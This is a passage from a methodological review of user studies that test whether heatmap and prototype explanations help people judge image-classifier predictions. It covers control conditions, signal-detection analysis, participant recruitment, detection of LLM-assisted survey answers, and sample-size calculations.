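ProtoTree was not part of this test because its decisions follow a path through a tree instead of coming from a sum. Davoodi and colleagues consider HIVE's two tasks adequate for evaluating ProtoTree and say that HIVE found the tree structure interpretable. That is true of the fruit tree but overstates the bird results, where participants understood the structure and still couldn't judge the predictions.

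### Choosing between the top two classes

Several later studies kept HIVE's comparison of explanations but reduced the number of options to two. Participants saw a photograph and explanations for the model's two most probable classes. *InfoDisent* and *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) both asked them which of the two the model had predicted. Both studies therefore tested output prediction, not whether people can find the correct species.

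This is easy to miss because Borycki and colleagues say that their participants identified "the correct class". The researchers chose photographs at random from the test images, and classifiers like theirs are right on more than three-quarters of the CUB birds, so the model's choice and the true species are usually the same. The difference matters only for photographs the model gets wrong, and neither study reports results for those separately.

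InfoDisent and EPIC try to make prototypes clearer by showing each one as five training images with the matching region marked. A single patch of a sparrow's head could stand for its colour, its stripe or the shape of its beak. If five patches have only the stripe in common, the viewer can work out that the prototype represents the stripe.

This requires each channel in the network (one of the stacked grids that GradCAM also uses) to respond to a single feature. In an ordinary classifier, a channel often responds to several, so its five strongest images may have little in common. EPIC corrects this without changing the classifier's answers. Let *v* be the list of average channel values for a photograph and *A* the weights that turn them into class scores. EPIC multiplies *v* by a matrix *U* that separates the features, and multiplies the weights by the inverse of *U*:

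$$(A\,U^{-1})(U\,v) = A\,v$$

The two changes cancel out, so every class score stays the same. To find a good *U*, EPIC maximises a measure that Borycki and colleagues call purity. A channel's purity is its value divided by the length of the vector of all channel values, both taken at the point where that channel is strongest. With two channels, values of 4 and 3 give the stronger one a purity of 4/5, or 0.8. If the weaker channel falls to zero, purity rises to 1.

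InfoDisent separates the channels in a similar way but replaces the classifier's final stage, which changes the classifier's answers. With ResNet-50, a common network, accuracy on ImageNet drops from 80.8% to 67.8%. Someone who wants to explain a classifier that already works therefore has a reason to prefer EPIC, if its explanations are at least as helpful.

The table compares results on the CUB birds, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The last column converts accuracy into sensitivity, which for two options is d′ = √2 × *z*(accuracy).

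| Method | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 51.5% | 0.05 |
| EPIC | 55.0% | 0.18 |
| PIP-Net | 60.0% | 0.36 |
| ProtoConcepts | 62.1% | 0.44 |
| InfoDisent | 64.7% | 0.53 |
| LucidPPN | 67.9% | 0.66 |

ProtoConcepts (2023) also shows several images for each prototype, and LucidPPN (2024) likewise aims to clarify what a prototype refers to. *InfoDisent* quotes their scores and says its own study follows their design. Participants in those studies therefore probably answered the same question, but the wording may have differed. The original questionnaires are worth checking before citing these scores as evidence about either correctness or output prediction.

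The ranking also combines four separate studies with different participants and classifiers, so the safest comparisons are between methods that the same researchers tested. ProtoConcepts and ProtoPNet differed by 10.6 percentage points in one study, and LucidPPN and PIP-Net differed by 7.9 in another. These differences suggest that clearer prototypes help people follow the model. Showing five images per prototype isn't enough to ensure this, however, since EPIC does so and scored 55.0%. On ImageNet, where the classes are more familiar, EPIC reached 56.8% and InfoDisent 59.3%.

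ProtoPNet's 51.5% is surprisingly low. HIVE's participants picked the right species from four sets of ProtoPNet prototypes 54.5% of the time, and by the formula in the previous section, people with that sensitivity should choose correctly between two options about 76% of the time. The score is probably lower because the two-option task keeps only the wrong species that is hardest to rule out. In HIVE, two of the three wrong species ranked third and fourth, and were presumably easier to eliminate. Participants who always eliminated those two and then guessed would have scored 50%, close to the actual 54.5%. HIVE's participants may therefore have mostly ruled out unlikely species without being able to tell the two leading candidates apart.

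The 51.5% result is also far below the 96.0% that participants scored with ProtoPNet when Davoodi and colleagues asked them what the model had predicted. Those participants could see the species numbers and confidence levels for all ten prototypes. The participants who scored 51.5% almost certainly couldn't, since they could otherwise have picked the larger total. The two results suggest that people can follow ProtoPNet's arithmetic when they see the numbers but can't reconstruct it from the pictures.

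### Judging one prediction with InfoDisent and EPIC

Both studies also included an agreement task modelled on HIVE's, with 60 participants for each set of images, each answering 20 questions. Borycki and colleagues asked, "Based on the explanation, what do you think about the model's prediction?" Participants could answer that they were "fairly confident" or "somewhat confident" that the model was correct, or that it was incorrect.

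These labels show the problem with rating scales, because it's hard to say whether "fairly" or "somewhat" is stronger. This ambiguity doesn't affect the published accuracies, which depend only on whether participants thought the model was correct. The table converts these accuracies into acceptance rates, as for HIVE. The standard deviations in the two papers measure different things, so they can't be used to compare the methods.

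| Images | Method | Correct predictions accepted | Incorrect predictions accepted | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | InfoDisent | 80.7% | 57.3% | 0.68 | −0.53 |
| CUB | EPIC | 61.1% | 70.6% | −0.26 | −0.41 |
| ImageNet | InfoDisent | 60.2% | 44.7% | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| ImageNet | EPIC | 63.7% | 55.3% | 0.22 | −0.24 |

On the CUB birds, participants using EPIC accepted 70.6% of the wrong predictions but only 61.1% of the correct ones. Their sensitivity was below zero, so the explanations made wrong predictions look slightly more convincing than correct ones.

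Borycki and colleagues say that users had difficulty recognising incorrect predictions, as in earlier studies, but this understates the problem. EPIC's participants accepted incorrect predictions more often than correct ones, whereas participants in HIVE's main studies always accepted correct predictions at least slightly more often. With a classifier that is right 78% of the time, about 75% of the predictions that EPIC's participants accepted would be correct, compared with 82% of those they rejected.

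The gap is fairly large for 1,200 answers, although answers from the same person aren't independent. The study doesn't establish why it happened, but it may be because EPIC always shows the features that contributed most to the predicted class. If the classifier mistakes one sparrow for another because of a striking stripe on its head, the explanation will show five clear examples of that stripe, and the photograph will match them all. A correct prediction based on several subtle features might look less persuasive. Researchers could test this by checking whether people accepted wrong predictions most often when a single prototype dominated the explanation.

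InfoDisent did better on the birds, where its sensitivity was somewhat higher than in any of HIVE's main results. *InfoDisent* reports that its users were less overconfident than people guessing at random would be. This is true on ImageNet, where they accepted 44.7% of the wrong predictions, but not on the birds, where they accepted 57.3%.

EPIC's two results also show why the choice of question matters. Its explanations helped people identify the model's choice slightly more often than chance, but didn't help them judge whether that choice was right. A paper that reported only the two-option score could therefore present EPIC as a modest success. GradCAM's results differed between the two questions in a similar way for the birds that its classifier got wrong.

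### Generated prototypes and matching parts

Two studies from 2026 move further from HIVE's original questions. *ProDG* presents a method that creates prototypes with an image generator instead of taking them from training photographs. This could help a hospital that can't share its patients' scans. The method adjusts the generator's text input until the images strongly activate one channel of the classifier, then shows them as examples of what that channel detects.

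The researchers tested whether people could tell the resulting explanations apart by showing them a photograph with two sets of prototypes. One set started from the names of the classes that had activated the channels most strongly, and the other from classes chosen at random. Participants picked the set that better matched the photograph, and were right 73% of the time on ImageNet.

*ProDG* lists this figure beside EPIC's 57% and InfoDisent's 59%, but the tasks aren't equally difficult. EPIC and InfoDisent made people choose between the model's top two classes, which might be two breeds of dog. *ProDG* used a random class as the alternative, which usually looks nothing like the photograph, so people might choose between a dog and a typewriter. The score shows that people can tell relevant prototypes from irrelevant ones, but not that they could tell which of two plausible classes the model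 had chosen or which was correct. The reported spread and *p*-value also imply only about 60 to 75 answers. Accuracy was lower on the CUB birds, where even a random alternative is another bird.

Participants in the study also ranked the three methods by how well they reflected the model's decision. ProDG came first with an average rank of 1.85, ahead of InfoDisent (1.95) and EPIC (2.20); an average of 2 would mean no preference. These ranks measure what people like, since participants could not see how the model actually decided.

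*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) tests a more basic ability, whether people can recognise what a prototype stands for. Its method divides a photograph into regions and assigns each one to a concept, such as a wing or a wheel. It uses at most 16 of its 1,024 concepts for any one image, which keeps the explanation short. It learns the concepts without class or part labels.

The study had 120 participants and used photographs of birds and cars, along with a set of ImageNet photographs with labelled parts. Participants looked at a prototype and rated from 1 to 5 how consistently it captured the same part of an object. They then saw a new photograph with four marked regions and chose the one that matched the prototype. They were right 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net and 53% with CFM, a method that links its concepts to words, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

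The matching question is a better way to study similarity than HIVE's ratings. It has a right answer, so differences in how people use a rating scale don't matter, and it tests whether people can apply the prototype to a new image. If a prototype marks a wing in one photograph and a patch of sky in the next, participants will fail.

However, recognising a part is much easier than recognising a species. A participant can match a head to a head without noticing anything that separates a clay-coloured sparrow from a Brewer's sparrow. In DisParQ, the concept records that a region is a head, and a separate code, which Pardyl and colleagues call an attribute, records what this particular head looks like. The matching question covers only the concept, but classification also needs information from the attributes. Removing them lowered the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the model's output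 by 12.2 percentage points.

A researcher could test how people judge the similarity of attributes by marking the same part on four similar birds and asking which one the model would score as closest to the prototype. If people could do this reliably, they could make the kind of similarity judgment that a prototype explanation requires. The researcher would still need an agreement or distinction task to find out whether this ability helped them recognise a wrong prediction.

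## Control conditions that isolate the effect of the explanation

HIVE's agreement studies can't establish that explanations make people accept wrong predictions, because every participant saw an explanation. Participants might have accepted the same predictions without one.

To isolate the effect of the explanation, a researcher needs a randomly assigned control group that sees the same photographs and predictions without the explanation. Kim and colleagues didn't include one because, with the class names hidden, that group would have had no relevant information.

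This is a good reason to skip the control in a distinction task, where people without explanations can only guess. In an agreement task, it is only half right. Suppose people without explanations accept a share *a* of the predictions. They can't tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, so *a* is the same for both. If people with explanations accept a share *H* of the correct predictions and *F* of the incorrect ones, the effects of the explanation on acceptance are:

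$$\text{effect on correct} = H - a, \qquad \text{effect on incorrect} = F - a$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves *H* − *F*, because *a*, people's default willingness to accept a prediction, cancels out. A researcher therefore doesn't need a control group to measure how well explanations help people separate right from wrong predictions. But to find out whether explanations made people more willing to accept wrong predictions, the researcher has to know *a*.

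HIVE's results don't show whether GradCAM heatmaps made people accept more or fewer incorrect predictions on birds. With the heatmaps, participants accepted 67.2% of incorrect predictions (*F*). If they would have accepted 50% without heatmaps, the heatmaps raised that share by about 17 percentage points. If they would have accepted 70%, the heatmaps lowered it by about 3.

### What each comparison isolates

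With a control group that sees only the prediction, researchers can tell whether the explanation had an effect, but not why. A coloured overlay might make people look at the photograph for longer, or make the program seem more scientific, regardless of what it marks. Further control conditions can separate these effects.

| Participants see the prediction with | Compare with | What the difference measures |
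|---|---|---|
| The classifier's confidence | The prediction alone | The effect of the confidence score |
| An uninformative heatmap | The prediction alone | The effect of seeing any heatmap at all |
| The real heatmap | An uninformative heatmap | The effect of what the heatmap marks |
| A heatmap for another class | The real heatmap | Whether people respond to the evidence for this particular class |
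| Similar training images | The real heatmap | Whether examples help more than highlighted regions |

The confidence condition matters because the classifier already outputs a probability that an app can display. A heatmap is hard to justify if it helps people less than seeing "60% sure" does.

An uninformative heatmap must not depend on the classifier, and researchers have made them in two ways. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a map of whatever stands out to the eye, such as a bright patch on a dark background. Nguyen and colleagues used a separate network that finds the main object in any photograph. People can still learn something about the picture from either kind, and both may look different from the real heatmaps, which could affect how much people trust them.

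A closer match would be a real GradCAM heatmap borrowed from another photograph in the study. It would have the same colours and smoothness but highlight the wrong location. In bird photographs, the highlighted area might still often fall on the bird, because photographers tend to centre it. If people did as well with borrowed heatmaps as with the correct ones, the exact location of the colour was evidently not helping them.

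To test the effect of class-specific evidence, a researcher could label a photograph "clay-coloured sparrow" but show the heatmap for Brewer's sparrow. GradCAM heatmaps for two similar species probably look much alike, so participants might accept the label almost as often as they would with the matching heatmap. Replacing ProtoPNet's patches with those of another species should lower acceptance more, provided people compare the patches with the photograph. The researcher should tell participants about the swap afterwards.

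### How much acceptance comes from the explanation

The study by Nguyen and colleagues, published in 2021, comes closest to supplying HIVE's missing control. Its participants saw a photograph, the name of the predicted class and the classifier's confidence, and answered yes or no to whether the prediction was correct. One group saw nothing more. Each of the other four groups saw one addition:

- a GradCAM heatmap
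- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation (EP), which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the score for the predicted class
- the main-object heatmap, which ignores the classifier
- the three training images from the predicted class that the classifier represents as most similar to the photograph (its nearest neighbours).

The classifier was ResNet-34, which labelled 73.31% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The researchers ran the study once with everyday ImageNet categories and once with Stanford Dogs, a set of 120 breeds. For each run, they chose 150 photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, 150 that it labelled incorrectly, and 150 that they altered very slightly to make the classifier fail.

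Participants practised on five photographs with feedback and then answered 40 questions. Ten were easy questions to check that people were paying attention, and the analysis used the other 30. After the researchers removed those who did badly on these checks, 161 people remained in the ImageNet study and 159 in the dog study, with at least 30 in each group. Before every question, all groups read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three randomly chosen examples of it.

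The table covers the unaltered photographs. The acceptance rates come from the published accuracies, and d′ (sensitivity) and *c* (bias towards answering yes or no) are calculated from those rates.

| Images | Shown besides the confidence score | Correct predictions accepted | Incorrect predictions accepted | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Nothing | 85.6% | 39.2% | 1.34 | −0.39 |
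| ImageNet | GradCAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 1.47 | −0.50 |
| ImageNet | EP | 86.7% | 39.7% | 1.37 | −0.42 |
| ImageNet | Main-object heatmap | 83.8% | 39.6% | 1.25 | −0.36 |
| ImageNet | Nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% | 1.58 | −0.45 |
| Dogs | Nothing | 75.1% | 58.3% | 0.47 | −0.44 |
| Dogs | GradCAM | 77.9% | 60.5% | 0.50 | −0.52 |
| Dogs | EP | 79.0% | 67.5% | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| Dogs | Main-object heatmap | 71.2% | 53.8% | 0.46 | −0.33 |
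| Dogs | Nearest neighbours | 79.6% | 67.0% | 0.39 | −0.63 |

The dog study is more relevant to the birdwatcher, because most people can't identify the breeds unaided. Participants who saw no explanation accepted 58.3% of the wrong predictions, close to HIVE's average of 60%. GradCAM raised this by about 2 percentage points, and EP and the nearest neighbours by about 9. So Kim and colleagues are probably right that explanations can make people more accepting, but most of the acceptance in the dog study was not due to explanations.

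People who saw GradCAM heatmaps of dogs accepted 6.7 points more of the correct predictions and 6.7 points more of the incorrect ones than people who saw the main-object heatmap. If this difference is real, the content of the GradCAM heatmaps made predictions more persuasive without helping people judge them. But each rate is based on only about 300 answers, so a difference between two groups has a standard error of at least 4 points, and GradCAM's 2-point effect on wrong predictions could easily be chance.

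The main-object heatmap was not a neutral control, because it made people less willing to accept the classifier's predictions than showing no heatmap did. Nguyen and colleagues suggest its poor quality may have put people off.

The confidence score may have mattered much more than any of the explanations. In the dog study's confidence-only group, people accepted 33% of wrong predictions when the classifier's confidence was below 0.3, and 74% when it was 0.8 or higher. But the photographs in the two ranges also differed, and a wrong label that the classifier assigns with high confidence may look more plausible to a person. Every group saw the score, so the study can't separate these effects and measures only what an explanation adds to the score.

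Counting all the photographs, including the altered ones, people who saw nearest neighbours were right 76.1% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 72.4% for people who saw only the classifier's confidence. On the dogs, nearest neighbours lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%, a statistically significant difference. For ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues report that nearest neighbours had a significant advantage over GradCAM and the main-object heatmap.

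This is probably because examples help when people can see the difference between classes. If a classifier mistakes a bee-eater for a lorikeet, three photographs of lorikeets make the mistake obvious. But when it confuses two nearly identical dog breeds, photographs of the wrong breed seem to confirm its answer.

These accuracies come from a test in which two-thirds of the predictions were wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do on unaltered photographs with right and wrong predictions in their natural proportions. They compared these estimates with a simple rule that accepts a prediction if the classifier's confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. On the dog photographs, the rule made the right decision 81.1% of the time. The confidence-only and heatmap groups did worse than the rule, while the nearest-neighbour group did slightly better, at 82.9%.

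Nearest neighbours thus went from one of the worst explanations to the best when errors became rarer. People who saw them accepted 97% of the classifier's correct high-confidence predictions, and these predictions made up 71% of the natural mix. As with HIVE's results, whether greater acceptance is a problem depends on how often the classifier is wrong.

On ImageNet, the confidence-only group beat the rule by 4 points, and the three heatmap groups beat it by about 6 to 8. One of those three groups saw the main-object heatmap, which contains no information about the classifier, so part of the heatmap groups' gain can't have come from such information. Without that condition, a reader would probably have credited the whole gain to the explanations.

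### When people do better without the explanation

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020), a comparison with guessing would have led to the wrong conclusion. The researchers showed people a photograph and its correct label, told them a computer had misidentified it, and asked which of five wrong labels the computer had chosen. The other four labels were random ImageNet categories. Some participants also saw five heatmaps, made with GradCAM, SmoothGrad and three settings of EP. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps from several copies of the photograph, each with random noise added.

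In the better-controlled of two experiments, participants who saw heatmaps were right 63% of the time, while those who saw the same 200 photographs without heatmaps were right 73% of the time. The second group could often guess the classifier's mistake because only one of the five labels resembled anything in the picture. Random guessing would give 20%, so without this control group, the 63% would have looked like a clear success for the heatmaps.

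The experiment collected 1,000 answers in each condition, from 42 people who saw heatmaps and 63 who didn't. Nobody took part in both conditions. In the earlier experiment, the two conditions used different photographs and most participants took part in both, but the result was similar (73% with heatmaps and 81% without).

Heatmaps did harm mainly on two kinds of classifier mistake. When the classifier had confused two things that look alike, participants' accuracy in the second experiment was 66% with heatmaps and 84% without. When it had relied on the surroundings, such as predicting "shower curtain" because the picture showed a bathroom, their accuracy was 41% with heatmaps and 59% without. Heatmaps seemed to help slightly when the classifier had used only part of the object or labeled a different object in the picture, but those differences were not significant.

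Shen and Huang suggest that the heatmaps may not have been good enough, or that a heatmap may be the wrong format. Seeing five heatmaps at once may also have distracted people from the obvious strategy of looking for a similar object. A third group shown five uninformative heatmaps would help distinguish these possibilities. If that group also scored about 63%, distraction would be the likely cause, but if it scored 73%, the real heatmaps must have misled people.

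Colin and colleagues included such a condition in a study that, like the one in *Sparks of Explainability*, taught people to predict a classifier's output. In each of three rounds, people studied five examples and then predicted the output for seven new photographs without explanations. There were eight groups of about 30 people. One group saw no explanations, one saw the uninformative heatmap, and the other six each saw heatmaps from a different method.

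They ran this experiment on three problems. In the first, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart, and the third used kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three rounds for four of the eight groups.

| Shown with the examples | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
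|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Uninformative heatmap | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| GradCAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |

Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their results support this only weakly, because participants shown the uninformative heatmap did worse than those shown no explanation on two of the problems and slightly better on the leaves. The differences are between 1.5 and 4 percentage points, which is small for groups of 30, and the significance tests they describe compare only the real methods, not the uninformative heatmap, with no explanation.

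The uninformative heatmap is more useful for ruling out the possibility that GradCAM users did better on the first problem simply because coloured pictures held their attention. If that were the reason, the uninformative heatmap should have helped too, but GradCAM users scored 24 points higher than people who saw it. They must have learned something from where the colour was, presumably that the classifier was relying on the snow.

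None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows which regions of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those regions did. If the heatmap highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour mattered. Across the three problems, heatmaps were less useful when the regions they marked looked similar in both classes. Sparrows are closer to the foxes in this respect than to the huskies and wolves, so the large GradCAM gain is unlikely to carry over to the birdwatcher.

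### Comparing better and worse explanations

More recent experiments have compared versions of the same kind of explanation. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) looked for a better way to choose example images. An ordinary nearest-neighbour method picks the members of the predicted class that most resemble the photograph. When the prediction is wrong, these examples may be unusual members of the class that look like something else, which makes the mistake harder to spot.

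Their method instead picks typical members of the class. It builds an average image by taking the median of each pixel across the class, and finds the regions that matter most for recognising the class. It then chooses the three training images closest to the average in those regions. The chosen images were further than ordinary neighbours from the image being classified (6.87 against 4.92 on the researchers' distance measure) but closer to the class average (4.14 against 5.55).

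The researchers tested both methods on 98 people, using handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they chose because it would be unfamiliar. Each person saw 36 digits, half of them misclassified, and rated from 1 to 5 how correct each prediction was.

| | Ordinary neighbours | Feature-guided neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong predictions | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of correct predictions | 4.35 | 4.33 |
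| Share of predictions judged accurately | 65% | 70% |
| Seconds per digit | 15.7 | 12.9 |

Typical examples made people more doubtful of wrong predictions but barely changed their ratings of correct ones. This is the desired pattern, because a general shift towards doubt would have lowered both ratings. Trust in the system and satisfaction with it did not differ significantly between the groups.

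However, Ford and Keane had no group that saw the predictions without neighbours. Ordinary neighbours can make people more accepting of wrong labels, as they did with the dogs. The rating of 2.49 could therefore mean that typical examples help people find errors, or only that they mislead people less than ordinary neighbours do. A group without neighbours would settle this, but its members would need another way to recognise the digits, such as a chart with one example of each.

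Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied the accuracy of the heatmap. They used line graphs instead of photographs so that participants couldn't rely on recognising an object. Each graph rose and fell at random and contained one artificial peak or valley, which determined its class. The "AI" was simulated and always followed this rule. A heatmap marked the part of the graph that mattered, but didn't show whether it was a peak or a valley.

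The researchers made the heatmap less accurate by moving the highlighted region sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the right place, while keeping its colours and general appearance the same. They randomly assigned 200 people to one of the four accuracy levels. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 test predictions without it.

| Overlap with the right region | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
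|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The drop from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, and there was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants stayed near chance, though 23 of the 51 predicted at least 80% of the test graphs correctly. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 75%.

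Moving the heatmap is a better-controlled comparison than switching methods, because two methods may also differ in how sharp or cluttered their heatmaps look. But all four groups saw heatmaps, so, as Baer and colleagues point out, they can't tell whether the least accurate ones were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place. If a group without heatmaps scored above 52.5%, that would show that the least accurate heatmaps were harmful.

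The numbers don't transfer to photographs, where people can recognise the object without help. Baer and colleagues describe one image experiment, by Morrison and colleagues, in which people classified birds with an AI's support. Deliberately wrong explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. A study that compares wrong explanations with right ones also needs a group without explanations to show whether the right ones help.

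A researcher could easily apply the technique to a GradCAM study by shifting each heatmap a fixed distance and checking whether people's judgments got worse. If they didn't, people weren't using the heatmap's location.

### Recommended conditions for each task

In an agreement task with hidden names, a group that sees the prediction alone has very little to judge. The researcher can fix this by showing everyone three example images of the predicted species, as Kim and colleagues did in the second version of their heatmap studies. Three groups are then enough for most purposes:

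- the photograph, the prediction and the examples
- the same, with a heatmap borrowed from another photograph
- the same, with the real heatmap.

The first group also tests whether the examples would have worked equally well without the heatmap, which HIVE left open. The difference in *c* between the first two groups shows how much more accepting people become when they see a heatmap, whatever its content. A higher d′ in the third group than in the second means that the content of the real heatmap helped. For prototype methods, the second group can see patches from a different species instead.

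To directly test Kim and colleagues' claim about confirmation bias, a researcher should add two groups that see no examples, one with the real explanation and one without. Their answers would supply the missing value of *a*. If the finished app will show a confidence score, every group should see it. Otherwise researchers may credit the heatmap with information that users would have got from the score anyway.

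A distinction task needs different control conditions because the four explanations are also the four options, so showing the heatmap for another class would only change which options people had. A group without explanations is essential when the class names are visible, since people may do well from the names alone, as they did in Shen and Huang's experiments. When the names are hidden, the 25% accuracy expected from guessing can replace that group.

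The main risk with heatmaps in this task is that people follow the strength of the colour. One group should therefore see the four real heatmaps, and another four plain squares, each filled with the average colour of one heatmap. If both groups do equally well, people gain nothing from seeing which part of the bird is marked. The group with squares might even do better with BagNet, whose predicted class always has the highest average. Two further groups would see example images of each candidate species, one with the heatmaps and one without, to show whether heatmaps add anything to a direct comparison of the birds.

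In both tasks, all groups should judge the same photographs. Each person should take part in only one condition, so that nothing they learn from the explanations carries over to the control. Extra groups cost little; at HIVE's price of $70 for 50 participants, the three groups recommended for the agreement task would cost about $210.

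## Participants, sample size and statistical analysis

A study with three groups of 50 people costs little but can detect only large differences between explanations. HIVE is a good example for calculating how large the differences must be, because Kim and colleagues published most of the figures needed.

### Recruitment, pay and attention

Kim and colleagues hired 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), 50 for each of their 19 studies. Workers had to be based in the United States, have completed more than 1,000 MTurk tasks and have had at least 98% of their past work approved. For each study, they prepared ten sets of photographs and gave each set to five people.

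Participants earned $12 an hour. GradCAM sessions lasted 6.9 minutes on average, so 50 people earned about $69, close to the published cost of $70. The same calculation gives about $136 for a ProtoPNet study of the same size, where sessions lasted 13.6 minutes. MTurk charges a fee on top of these wages.

An approval rate reflects only a participant's past work, so researchers usually add attention checks. In a bird study, a check could show a photograph of a duck beside three example images of hummingbirds. Someone who accepts "hummingbird" as the correct prediction probably isn't paying attention.

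An attention check should be separate from the answers the study measures. In the EPIC studies, Borycki and colleagues excluded people who gave the same answer to every question, and recruited replacements until they had 60 valid responses for each set of images. In an agreement task, this rule could remove someone who found every prediction convincing, and the study would then understate acceptance. Excluding people for low accuracy on the main questions would be worse, because it would make any explanation look helpful.

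Readers also need to know how many participants the checks excluded. *eTracer* (2026), which tests a tool for tracing text to its evidence, is a good example. It reports the required approval rate (95% or more), the hourly pay (£15.85) and the number of participants excluded (one of 31).

### Whether lay participants can stand in for experts

Kim and colleagues used bird species partly so that participants would have to rely on the explanations rather than their own knowledge. Like the birdwatcher, most MTurk workers probably can't name a sparrow's species, but they have less reason to care about the answer. A bonus for accuracy would give them more reason to care. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study, raffled two $100 gift cards among participants who answered correctly.

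Lay participants are a poor substitute for ornithologists. An expert may know that a stripe on the crown separates two sparrows, and so learn something from a heatmap on the crown that a novice would miss. But the expert can often name the bird unaided, so the explanation adds less. A study of novices can't show which of these effects is larger. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal evaluation would involve domain experts or an application's actual users.

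Experts are hard to recruit, however. *Generative Gap Filling* obtained usable answers from 465 people on Prolific, a recruitment platform, but from only 48 lawyers and judges. A sensible plan is to fix the problems in the design with lay participants, then ask a smaller number of experts to judge more photographs each. The experts should see the class names, since hiding the names would prevent them from using much of what they know.

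### AI-generated answers

Kim and colleagues ran their studies before AI chatbots were in wide use, so anyone who repeats them on MTurk today will probably get much worse data.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, posted the same five-minute survey about drones on MTurk and Prolific in July and August 2025. On both platforms, they accepted only people in the United States with an approval rate above 98%, almost the same filter as HIVE's. They suspected participants of using a large language model if they copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something into every written answer, or admitted to using one. By these criteria, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination.

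Xu and Malkin couldn't verify who had used an LLM, but errors in their method are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The figure for Prolific is less certain. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a study from summer 2024 in which about a third of Prolific respondents said they used LLMs for written answers.

HIVE's tasks consist mostly of clicks, so participants have little opportunity to paste in LLM-written text, but those who would do so may click carelessly instead. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4% of suspected LLM users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others, although the leading chatbots could answer it. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used an LLM for the written questions and clicked through the rest. Random clicking makes explanations look less useful than they are.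 If 40% of participants click at random, a true gap of 20 percentage points between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect predictions shrinks to 12.

A participant who shows the screen to a chatbot could cause the opposite error. The chatbot might recognise the sparrow, and the participant could then pick the right species without using the explanation. Hiding the class names makes this harder but doesn't prevent it if the screen shows example images of each candidate.

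The evidence on safeguards is mixed:

- **Asking people not to use AI.** Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked, compared with 4 of the 50 they didn't ask. A difference that small could be chance.
- **Asking people afterwards whether they used it.** On MTurk, 38.8% said yes, after an assurance that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. Nobody on Prolific did, including the people whose copying and pasting looked suspicious.
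- **Blocking copy and paste.** This backfired on MTurk, where 29.4% of participants then gave irrelevant or one-word answers.
- **Removing the fastest participants.** Suspected LLM users tended to take longer than the others, with a median of about 10 minutes compared with 6.
- **Adding an open question.** Asked the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected LLM users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most of the others wrote "round" or "circle".
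- **Showing a video.** *Generative Gap Filling* cites a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed an attention check based on a video, compared with 17% of runs by AI agents.

AI agents, which can operate a web browser and complete a whole survey, are the hardest to detect. Xu and Malkin found no participants using them in 2025. When they tried several agents themselves, the agents often identified themselves as AI, so it is worth asking participants directly whether they are AI. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that software that detects machine-written text caught simple uses of LLMs, but its performance fell towards chance when an agent played the part of a particular respondent. Combining several behavioural clues worked better.

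For a study like HIVE, the best combination is probably a platform other than MTurk, a video check, an open question, and a record of clicks and switches between browser tabs. The consent form should mention the recording. Xu and Malkin told participants about the recording in their study and paid everyone, including those they suspected.

### What 50 people can detect

The power of a study is the chance that it will find a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. For two groups of *n* people, the smallest difference that meets this standard is approximately:

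$$\text{difference} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SD \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

*SD* is the standard deviation of participants' scores, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Many of HIVE's standard deviations are between 20 and 35 points. With an *SD* of 30 and 50 people per group, the smallest detectable difference is about 17 points.

| Difference to detect | People per group, *SD* of 20 | People per group, *SD* of 30 | Wages for two groups, *SD* of 30 |
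|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 16 | 35 | $97 |
| 15 points | 28 | 63 | $174 |
| 10 points | 63 | 141 | $389 |
| 5 points | 251 | 565 | $1,560 |

The wages are calculated for sessions as long as those in HIVE's GradCAM studies. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people, but even a study that can detect a difference of 10 points costs less than $400.

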